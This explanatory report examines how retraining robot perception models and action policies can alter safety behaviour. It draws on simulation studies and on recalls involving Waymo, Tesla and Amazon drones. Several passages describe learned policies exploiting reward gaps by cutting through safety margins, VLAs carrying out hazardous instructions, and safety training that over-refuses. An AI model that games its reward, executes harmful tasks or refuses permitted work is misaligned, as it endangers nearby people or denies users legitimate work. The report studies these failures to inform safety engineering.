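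A team that chooses a larger network to reduce misses has to weigh that gain against the extra time the network takes to run. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) argues that more computing can improve a decision but also means the decision relies on older information, so the risk may not fall steadily as computing increases.

### When a more accurate model leads to worse decisions

Engineers tune a planner by watching how the robot behaves with its current model, so their settings compensate for that model's errors, often without anyone having recorded them. Suppose a robot estimates a person's distance from the height of the detection box, and engineers calibrated the conversion to give correct distances with a model that drew boxes 5% too tall. If a retrained model draws the boxes correctly, the old calibration makes every person appear 5% further away. The robot then estimates that a worker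 2.1 metres away is 2.2 metres away, and brakes 10 cm closer to the worker than before.

One error can also hide another. In one image that Cong and Luong tested, the detector missed a bus outside the car's path at low resolution but found it at high resolution. The software that converts detections into positions on the road then wrongly placed the bus inside the path, so the controller braked hard. At low resolution, this position error had no effect because the detector missed the bus.

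When higher resolution changed the outcome, it made it worse in 34% to 62% of cases across four sets of driving data and several controllers and planners. On all 850 nuScenes scenes, using the higher resolution throughout did not reliably reduce the penalty for bad braking decisions. An ideal selection that used it on at most a fifth of the images cut the penalty by 31%. A moving car could not make that selection, which requires knowing the right answer in advance, but the result indicates how much of the benefit the harmful changes cancelled. Ordinary measures of detection quality were a poor guide to whether decisions improved. On the nuScenes images where both the detection score and the decision changed, one improved while the other got worse in 25% to 51% of cases.

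Raising the resolution leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is not retraining. Cong and Luong also scored each decision separately, so an early mistake could not affect a later one. The percentages therefore don't measure how often retrained robots would fail, but the mechanism is the same whatever changed the list of objects. Cong and Luong also found that the same change in perception could help one planner and harm another, so a good result with one planner is weak evidence of how others will perform.

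*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several perception methods in a closed loop, with a simulated car that drove 155 routes three times each. The car had a preventable collision in 6 of the 465 runs when the detector processed the whole camera image at full resolution, and in 2 runs with a method that chose where to look by testing which hypothetical objects would change the planner's decision. That difference could be due to chance, but the second method also caused significantly fewer unnecessary hard stops. Braking commands took effect in the same simulation step, so the comparison doesn't include any harm from longer computing time.

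### Collisions and near misses in simulated driving

The largest effect on collisions comes from a study of deliberate attacks, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). In highway simulations, when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The car began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and its controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the gap between the vehicles fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal conditions.

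There is no reason to expect a retrained model to lose the vehicle ahead as often as an attacker can make it disappear, so the collision rate doesn't carry over. But when a retrained model does miss something, the same sequence of events applies. Twelve missed images in a row at 30 images a second still last 0.4 seconds, and a tracker that has dropped a person still has to confirm them again from the beginning.

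Perception can also fail this badly without an attack. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated cruise control that relied on a camera and two neural networks, in varied weather. They collected 45 scenarios in which the car violated its safety requirements. Correcting the networks' estimates at run time kept the car safe in 33 of them, which suggests that perception, rather than the controller, was the main cause.

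A late detection can change how a car brakes without causing a collision. In a simulation for *CARE* (2026), a pedestrian ran out from behind a parked vehicle. When camera images determined where the car's laser sensor concentrated its measurements, the car detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres, braked in every run and passed at least 5.7 metres away. When earlier measurements determined this instead, the car detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres, braked in three of five runs and passed 4.0 metres away. No run ended in a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have rated the two methods equal.

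Missed objects also account for only a minority of collisions, at least in cars that a single large network drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined cases in which such networks planned a path that would have hit an object in a recorded scene. The network had detected the object in 71% to 85% of these cases and missed it in 10.6% to 20.7%. Most of the errors therefore came after detection, and a team that only counts missed objects would overlook them.

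These studies disturbed one model or compared different designs. None replaced a model with its retrained successor, and none used a warehouse robot. Warehouse robots move more slowly than cars, which gives the model more time to detect a person it missed at first, but they also work much closer to people.

### The cost of a false stop

If stopping cost nothing, an engineer could set the decision threshold close to zero and let the robot halt for anything that faintly resembled a person. Because it does cost something, the robot should stop only when:

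p > F / (F + M)

If failing to stop for a real person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop when the probability that a person is there reaches about 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad and the confidence score were a true probability. The score usually isn't a true probability, and retraining can change how likely it is that a person is there when the score is 0.5.

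At 30 images a second, the robot makes this decision 108,000 times an hour. If the model falsely detects a person in one image out of a thousand, a robot that reacts to single images will stop 108 times an hour. If the errors are independent, waiting for two detections in a row reduces this to about once in nine hours, and waiting for three reduces it to about once in 9,000 hours. Each additional image adds 8.7 cm to the separation distance in the example above. But a reflection that stays in view produces the same error repeatedly, so waiting helps much less in that case than the calculation suggests.

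The harm a false stop can do depends on the robot and what is around it. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and so may a robot in an aisle. A forklift travelling at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres if its driver takes a second to react, and another 2.2 metres while braking. If the robot ahead stops within half a metre, the forklift has to be at least 3.1 metres behind to avoid hitting it. A robot that brakes from 1.0 m/s in 0.30 seconds also subjects a carton it is carrying to a sideways force of about a third of the carton's weight, which may be enough to pull it off a suction gripper.

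A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it stops. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), its stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its step, so engineers have to calculate the separation distance from the longest stopping time they have measured. If a false detection cuts power to the legs, the robot may fall on someone who was not in danger.

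For a slow wheeled robot, failing to stop for a person is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. But an operator whose robots keep halting for reflections will want a higher detection threshold or a longer confirmation time, and both delay the detection of real people. Slowing the robot gradually as a person approaches makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the operator has less reason to ask for either change.

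## What changes when the retrained model produces the movement itself?

A learned policy has no separate planner, so the same parameters determine where the warehouse arm goes, how quickly it accelerates, how hard it grips, when it waits and what it does after a carton slips. Retraining can change all of these at once, even on tasks the new data do not cover. The motor controller's limits and the protection path still apply.

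### How chunks affect speed and hesitation

Two settings determine how a VLA turns its chunks of actions into movement. The prediction horizon is the number of actions in a chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk. At 20 actions a second, a robot with an execution horizon of five switches four times a second. If a worker's hand enters the path just after the camera records an image, the rest of the current chunk will not account for it. *πR²* (2026) calls this unsuitable for tasks in which things move. Its method gives the policy new joint readings at every control step, while the slower image features update in the background.

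Switching more often can make motion jerky. *FutureRTC* (2026) points out that short execution horizons often have this effect because a new chunk may not start where the last one ended. If the gap is 2 cm and the robot has a twentieth of a second to cross it, the command requires a sudden movement at 0.4 m/s.

Many robots compute the next chunk of actions while they carry out the current one. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), this lets π0 respond to an object slipping from a gripper within the time it takes to compute a chunk, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds. Otherwise, the robot might first have to finish a chunk lasting a second. The total delay on a real robot is longer than the computation alone. *When to Switch* (2026) reports 271 to 372 milliseconds per call, including camera capture and network transfer.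 In one configuration, the average call took 37 milliseconds longer than the robot's remaining actions, so the robot ran out of commands and paused. A slower retrained model would lengthen such pauses.

Touch sensors can speed up the response to a slip. In *T-WLA* (2026), a separate module uses touch readings to revise the camera-based policy's actions before the robot carries them out. A team that retrains only the policy therefore still has to test it with the module.

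More training can change how long a robot hesitates. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, had a robot arm pick a red cube from a conveyor belt that stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 cm/s. They compared versions of π0.5 saved after 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. The longer-trained version barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so when the robot switched chunks often, it kept repeating this slow start without getting past it. The earlier version did best with an execution horizon of five actions per chunk (71% success in 45 trials), and the later one with 15 (67%).

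A team that installs the longer-trained version but keeps the old setting may therefore get a robot that stalls. Raising the setting to 15 increases the time between switches from 0.25 to 0.75 seconds. If the stop depended on the policy, the extra half-second would add 1.3 metres to the protective separation distance in the earlier example, where a person and an arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s.

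The rate at which the robot carries out actions also matters. On the fast belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 actions a second increased one method's successes from 2 to 14 out of 15 trials. The parameters stayed the same, but the arm made the same movements 50% faster, so any safety calculation based on the old speed no longer applied.

### Copying the demonstrators' habits

Most VLAs learn by imitation, which adjusts the parameters until the policy's actions match those of human demonstrators. A simple version minimises:

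error = Σ ‖policy(s_i) − a_i‖²

Here s_i is the situation at moment i, a_i is what the demonstrator did, and policy(s_i) is what the policy would do. The error is smallest when the policy reproduces everything the demonstrators did, including habits unrelated to the task. According to the VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues, safety is only implicit in demonstration data.

Suppose the original demonstrators carried cartons 15 cm clear of the shelf edge, and a new group, under pressure to record as many demonstrations as possible, carries them 5 cm clear. If half the examples come from each group, the error is smallest at 10 cm. The clearance has shrunk by a third, although nobody asked for that and every carton still arrives. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that badly designed data collection can encourage this preference for volume over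 quality.

Averaging two groups' demonstrations can also produce a worse movement than either group's own. If one group passes a pillar on the left and the other on the right, the average path leads into the pillar. Policies that generate actions from random noise, such as π0, can represent both routes and produce one of them. The share of demonstrations on each side then affects how often the robot passes on that side.

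Sinha and colleagues note that teams mostly collect recordings of successful attempts. If no carton slips in the new recordings, they don't show how to recover a slipping carton, and the robot has to rely on whatever recovery skills it retains from earlier training.

### What the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a number called the reward. If the reward counts only completed tasks, an arm that passes 2 cm from someone's elbow gets the same reward as one that passes 30 cm away. If the reward also favours speed, the closer path may score higher because it is shorter. Grip force raises the same problem. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that successfully picks up a bag of chips but crushes the chips.

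Including a safety margin in the reward makes breaking it more expensive, but may still leave it worthwhile. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, trained a robot arm to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle. Leaving out a similar penalty for a nearby wall, the reward at each step was:

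reward = 500 · (metres closer to the goal) − 10 · 1(less than 10 cm from the obstacle)

The penalty for one step inside the 10 cm margin therefore equals the reward for 2 cm of progress. Rewards also count 1% less for each step of delay. An attempt that starts 60 cm from the goal earns 300 points for progress, so delaying all of that reward by one step reduces it by about 3 points. By this rough calculation, a shortcut that enters the margin for one step increases the total reward if it saves four steps. Touching the obstacle reduces the total much more, because a further penalty applies at every remaining step. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward imposes no hard safety limit. They report contacts but not the arm's distance from the obstacle, so their results do not show whether it took such shortcuts.

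### Retraining for a larger obstacle

Sun and colleagues trained a policy to move a robot arm to a cube while avoiding a small obstacle. When they replaced the obstacle with a larger one, the policy steered the arm into it. Their system previews each attempt in a digital twin, a simulation that cameras keep in step with the real workspace, and sends commands to the real arm only if the preview succeeds. After a failure, training resumes in the twin from the old parameters. In the experiments, this retraining took about 15% as many steps as the original training.

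The experiments compared reinforcement learning alone with two ways of adding demonstrations. One adds an imitation term to the policy's own training objective. The other, called the dual-actor method, trains a separate imitation policy that influences the main policy only through the estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. Each method had six training runs, and the averages and spreads imply that every policy succeeded in either all 100 test attempts or none. The table gives the number of successful policies out of six.

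| Scene and demonstrations | Reinforcement learning alone | With imitation term | Dual-actor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger obstacle, near-ideal demonstrations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Larger obstacle, poor demonstrations from software | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Larger obstacle, complete human demonstrations | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Larger obstacle, human demonstrations that stop short of the goal | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Added pillar, complete scripted demonstrations | 0 | 3 | 5 |
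| Tall box, complete scripted demonstrations | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Moved goal, complete scripted demonstrations | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The imitation term did badly with poor demonstrations. A filter meant to ignore bad examples barely helped. One policy succeeded with the software's poor recordings, and none did with the human recordings that stopped short. The term probably pulled the policy towards movements that never finish the task, although the methods also differed in other ways. But with the tall box, the imitation term worked in all six runs, while the other two methods mostly failed. A team that validates a retraining method in one scene therefore cannot assume it will produce sound models in others.

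Retraining for the larger obstacle did not make the policy more adaptable either. Before further training, the original policy and all six policies retrained for the larger obstacle with reinforcement learning alone scored 0 out of 100 in each of the last three scenes. All the obstacles were stationary, and Sun and colleagues caution that if an obstacle moves, a path that was safe in the twin may be unsafe by the time the real arm follows it.

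Li, Han and colleagues tried a more limited form of reinforcement learning on the conveyor task. This method leaves the VLA's parameters unchanged and trains a small network to choose the noise from which the VLA generates its actions. Success on the hardest case rose from 0 of 5 trials to 9 of 15, but it fell for some of the nine combinations of cube position and belt speed. For the 1,000-step version, changing the execution horizon improved overall success at least as much, without any training.

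### More skill, more harm

Retraining that improves a robot's skill can also make it better at carrying out harmful instructions. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that require much the same movement but differ in whether it is safe, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They fine-tuned four VLAs in simulation on safe tasks only. As training continued, the models completed more of both the safe and the hazardous tasks. The early versions had been less dangerous mainly because they were less skilled. By the end, π0 completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of hazardous ones.

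Chen and colleagues then tested two versions of π0 on a real arm, in five groups of tasks. Each group had two safe instructions and one hazardous one, with 100 attempts per instruction. One version was trained only on safe demonstrations, while the other was also trained on an equal number of software-generated refusal examples, in which the arm approaches the objects but returns to its resting position before it can do harm.

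| Task | Safe success, safe examples only | Safe success, with refusals | Hazard completed, safe examples only | Hazard completed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby (a mannequin) | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning agents | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
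| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The refusal examples reduced the number of completed hazards from 198 in 500 attempts to 2 and left average success on safe tasks about the same. But success on safe tasks fell in two of the five groups. Without the large gain on the cigarette task, that average would have dropped from 48.3% to 45.5%.

An arm that fails to complete a hazardous task may have refused it, or may have tried and dropped the object. In simulation, Chen and colleagues therefore counted how often the arm reached the point just before harm, as well as how often it completed the task. For π0, the refusal examples cut the rate of reaching that point from 61% to 6%, so most of the improvement there came from the arm refusing the task. The real-arm figures cover only completed hazardous tasks.

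The real-arm test used one arm and one policy, with a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette. It compared two fine-tuned versions rather than a working robot before and after an update. The policy computed new actions only twice a second, so the results can't be used to judge how quickly the arm would react to a person. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly where the safe and hazardous tasks looked and sounded alike, which suggests that the policy had partly learned to recognise what dangerous scenes look like. The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so an arm trained on them may not refuse a task that involves an unfamiliar hazard.

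### Does added safety cost general skill?

Researchers disagree about whether post-training, the training that follows the initial large-scale stage, can make a robot safer without eroding its general skill. Sinha and colleagues consider the question open and suggest that achieving both may require new training methods and model designs. They point out that much of the safety and performance of language models comes from post-training. Robot trials, however, are expensive and dangerous, and rarely include the unusual events that matter most.

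Chen and colleagues found that the refusal examples removed nearly all completed hazards with little loss of performance on safe tasks. However, Li and colleagues report in their survey that improving safety awareness in current benchmarks often reduces task success. A robot that refuses too often may be of no practical use.

Much of the disagreement depends on which tasks are tested. Chen and colleagues measured success on tasks for which the policy had demonstrations. To detect a loss of general skill, a team would have to compare both versions of the policy on tasks that appear in neither the safe examples nor the refusals. Without that comparison, the experiment supports the narrower claim that a policy can learn to refuse known hazards with little loss of success on the tasks it was shown.

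Fine-tuning for skill may also weaken a model's existing safety knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose this because a vision-language model without robot training recognised all the electrical, fire and privacy hazards in their test, but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away valuables. This evidence is indirect because π0 contains a different vision-language model.

### When co-workers expect the old robot

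People who work beside a robot learn how it moves and plan their movements around it. Suppose the warehouse arm always pauses for 0.8 seconds above a bin, and a worker uses the pause to take out a damaged carton, which takes 0.6 seconds. A retrained version pauses for only 0.3 seconds. It completes more picks per hour, but if the worker reaches in as before, the arm starts moving while their hand is still in the bin. If the protection path detects the hand, the arm stops. Otherwise, the arm may hit the worker.

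*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) described this kind of problem. People who receive advice from an AI system learn when to trust it, and a more accurate update can still make the team perform worse if it introduces errors where people had come to rely on the system. The paper proposed penalising new errors during retraining, much as focal distillation does. That work concerned advice rather than movement, and people usually have more time to reconsider bad advice than to react to a robot's movement when their hand is in a bin.

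Sinha and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal early. They note, as do Li and colleagues, that current robot models do not explicitly optimise for these qualities. Retraining can therefore make a robot's movements less predictable or legible without changing its success rate.

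A small experiment in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) suggests that people respond quickly to differences in a robot's policy. Participants moved a hand in front of a camera to collect diamonds on a screen while avoiding a virtual robot. They played four 45-second games with each of three robots, in random order. They waited significantly longer before reaching for a diamond with the robot labelled "reactive" than with either of the others, and they performed worst with it.

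The participants knew they were meeting different robots, or could at least find out without risk, whereas a worker may get no warning that an update has changed a familiar machine. An operator could measure the same hesitation in a workplace before and after an update. Longer hesitation would suggest that the robot had become harder to predict, while shorter hesitation could mean either that it had become easier to predict or that people trusted it too much.

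## What has happened when machines in service were updated?

The experiments described so far compared models in laboratories and simulations. The most detailed public records of updates to working machines concern cars and delivery drones in the United States. There, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that describes the defect, how the company found it and how it will fix it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, including those involving civil drones, and determines their probable cause.

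In three cases, involving Waymo, Tesla and Amazon, a software update changed how a machine moved. None of the records establishes that retraining was the cause. Waymo changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, but did not say whether this involved new parameters, a different model or rewritten code. Tesla's fault was in the communication between two chips, and Amazon's was in altitude readings. The cases are still relevant to retraining, because a retrained model can affect movement in the same way.

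### Waymo's cars and the school buses

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to wait until it finishes. Waymo's driverless taxis waited, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove on too early.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

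The feature had caused no such behaviour with the earlier predictions, so testing it before August would not have exposed the problem. Testing the new prediction method alone might also have missed it, because a correct prediction that a bus was about to leave would count as a success even though the car would then move before the children had finished crossing. According to Waymo, the cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working throughout, so counting missed objects would not have revealed the problem either.

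Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known case. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

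Installing a correction in stages limits the damage if the correction is faulty, but leaves the old fault in some cars for longer. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, during the rollout. Waymo did not state in its report whether that car had already received the new software.

### Did Waymo's correction work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

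That majority is less informative than it sounds because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If 10 incidents had occurred in the first nine weeks and 20 in the next fifty, two-thirds would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. School holidays and changes in fleet size also complicate the comparison. The agency's finding does establish that cars kept passing stopped buses, and NHTSA has yet to determine why.

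At least one later incident had a different immediate trigger. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, about two months after the correction. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

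This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The event does not prove that the November correction failed, because the car had stopped and then restarted after a human assistant gave a wrong answer. But the assistant was part of the system that put the car back in motion, so a test of the car's software alone would have left out the step that went wrong.

### Tesla's false emergency stops

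An update can also disturb a perception model without changing its parameters. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to customers with early access to its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) lists 11,704 recalled cars.

The release could interrupt communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them was asleep. The video-processing neural networks on that chip then ran less regularly than they should have. With other vehicles nearby, the networks could produce negative velocities, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking when there was no danger.

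Tesla did not explain how irregular processing led to negative velocities. The software may have compared images in the wrong order, which would make a car driving away at 15 m/s appear to be approaching at 15 m/s. Whatever the mechanism, a test that fed stored images to the networks at a steady rate would have missed the fault, as would a test drive that did not begin with the car waking from standby.

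Drivers began reporting false warnings and unnecessary braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. Cars with these features switched off no longer braked falsely, but they also could not brake automatically in a real emergency until they received a corrected release.

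By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 cars had the corrected release or a later one. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla repaired its fault in about a day, while Waymo took eight weeks, probably in large part because Tesla's fault was easier to notice. Tesla's cars had drivers, who had an obvious reason to complain when a car stopped suddenly and sounded a warning chime. A passenger in a driverless taxi may not notice that it has passed a school bus too early, and an empty taxi has no passenger to report it. A warehouse robot that makes unnecessary stops will likewise attract attention sooner than one that passes people more closely than before.

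### Amazon's drones that cut their motors in flight

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones switched off their propellers in the air over a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 had begun commercial deliveries the month before, but these were test flights. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents, describes the crashes. The first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut power 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

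Both drones estimated their altitude with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Because of faulty readings, the software registered landings that had not happened and shut down the propellers, as it should after a real landing. The two failures occurred within four minutes, which shows how a fault in shared software can disable several machines almost at once.

The NTSB's probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the board gave the New York Post much the same explanation.

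The role of rain is less certain. According to Bloomberg, the drones were flying in light rain, and the update had made the lidar more easily confused by it. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, and the short statement of probable cause does not mention rain. The case is therefore good evidence that an update produced a false altitude, but weaker evidence that it made the drones sensitive to wet weather.

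People also disagree about whether a backup sensor would have prevented the crashes. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected it. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the crashes said that the switches might have prevented them.

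Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the new drone was safer and more reliable than the old one, and that regulators had reviewed and validated its design.

The account of the older design partly supports the critics, because two working switches would have overridden the faulty lidar if the two-out-of-three rule also governed the motor shutdown. That doesn't show that the MK27 was safer overall, since the two models differed in many other ways. But Amazon's repair added other sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, which suggests that the company also saw a need for an independent check.

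The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March 2025. Amazon had paused commercial deliveries in January and resumed them in April. Amazon said the crashes were not the main reason for the pause and cited a separate problem with dust in Arizona, which could also disturb altitude readings. The fault was discovered at a test range, and the NTSB recorded no injuries.

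### When the old software is the danger

Leaving a working model alone also carries risk, as two recalls that Waymo filed in 2026 show. Both cover vehicles with software dating back to March 2022, and Waymo did not attribute the behaviour behind either recall to a recent update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles concerning flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but kept going. The perception system had detected the hazard, so retraining it to recognise floods better might not have changed the outcome.

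The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and altered maps to restrict its cars where and when fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent correction when it filed the recall on 6 May. A restriction on where a machine may work can take effect much sooner than a new model. If the warehouse arm fails to stop for workers in one particular aisle, its operator can close that aisle to the robot while engineers prepare and test an update.

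The other recall covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet was informed of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

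The company restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

The problem persisted into the autumn. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over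 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy and had no reports of collisions or injuries from these events.

Nothing published so far establishes whether the June update left part of the original fault in place or the later incidents had another cause. The old software had already driven cars into construction zones, so the later incidents don't show that Waymo should have kept it. It is better to compare the known fault with the regressions an update might introduce. Restricting the machine's use gives the operator time to look for those regressions without exposing the machine to the known fault.

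### What the records leave out

To show that retraining caused an incident, investigators would need to run the previous and retrained versions on the same sensor recordings, with everything else unchanged. If only the retrained version produced the dangerous output, they would also have to show that this output caused the movement. None of the recall reports contains such a comparison. Waymo's school-bus correction came with other changes to how the cars behaved around buses, so even if incidents fell afterwards, investigators could not tell from the fall which change had helped.

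Manufacturers write the recall reports themselves. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in all three reports described here, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. Accident investigators may also depend on what the operator tells them. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), on another MK30 test accident in February 2025, opens its analysis with Amazon's account of the flight. Outsiders can't check a company's claim about a model if they have neither the model nor its recordings, although the company usually has the best data and its account can be accurate.

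Twelve citations could reflect frequent failures at a few hundred stopped school buses or rare failures at many thousands. Waymo's report does not include the number of buses its cars encountered, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the report gives no rates for either people or cars.

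Citations also miss many incidents. The car that slowed to 5 mph on 22 September received none. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. These figures may cover a different period from Waymo's 12 citations, so the difference doesn't measure underreporting. The bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded passing vehicles. An incident involving a bus without them may leave no evidence unless a witness or the car's operator reports it. The total number of incidents NHTSA counted is also hidden from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

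Databases can also make the cause sound more certain than it is. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025) attributes the Oregon crashes to an "AI malfunction" in a summary labelled as AI-generated, but the NTSB's probable cause refers only to a software update. A researcher who counted such entries as failures of trained models would include a case in which no investigator had identified such a failure.

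Some incidents become public late or never receive a full investigation. According to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*, the Oregon crashes were undisclosed until Bloomberg reported them. In November 2025, an MK30 hit an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas. The Federal Aviation Administration opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classified the accident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. Comparing such minor incidents across software versions could reveal a regression before it injures anyone.

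The gap is wider for indoor robots. A fault in a warehouse arm's retrained model would not lead to a vehicle recall report or an aviation investigation like those described here. Workplace accident reporting usually begins with an injury. If an arm starts passing workers at 5 cm instead of 15 cm after an update and touches no one, the only evidence may be in the operator's logs, and only if the robot recorded its distance from people and its model version. The same applies to a humanoid that takes longer to stop or a mobile robot that brakes later. A lack of public cases would therefore be poor evidence that such changes are rare.

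## Which safeguards keep working whatever the model does?

Operators can limit the harm any version of the model can cause, even though they can't count on public records to warn them of a bad update. The usual design rule is to keep safety functions on a protection path with its own sensors, electronics and code. According to *Physical AI*, this separation works only if the safeguard enforces the right limits, acts in time, and is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the model.

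### Safeguards without a neural network

The warehouse arm's safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects with pulses of light and stops the arm when something enters a preset zone. It reacts the same way to a crouching worker and a cardboard box, so it still works if a retrained model can no longer tell them apart. But many scanners sweep a single horizontal plane, so they miss a hand that reaches in above it.

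Zones can also slow the arm, but usually in steps, unlike the straight-line slowdown in the earlier example. According to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot under ISO 10218-2 typically runs at a fixed fraction of its normal speed in each zone.

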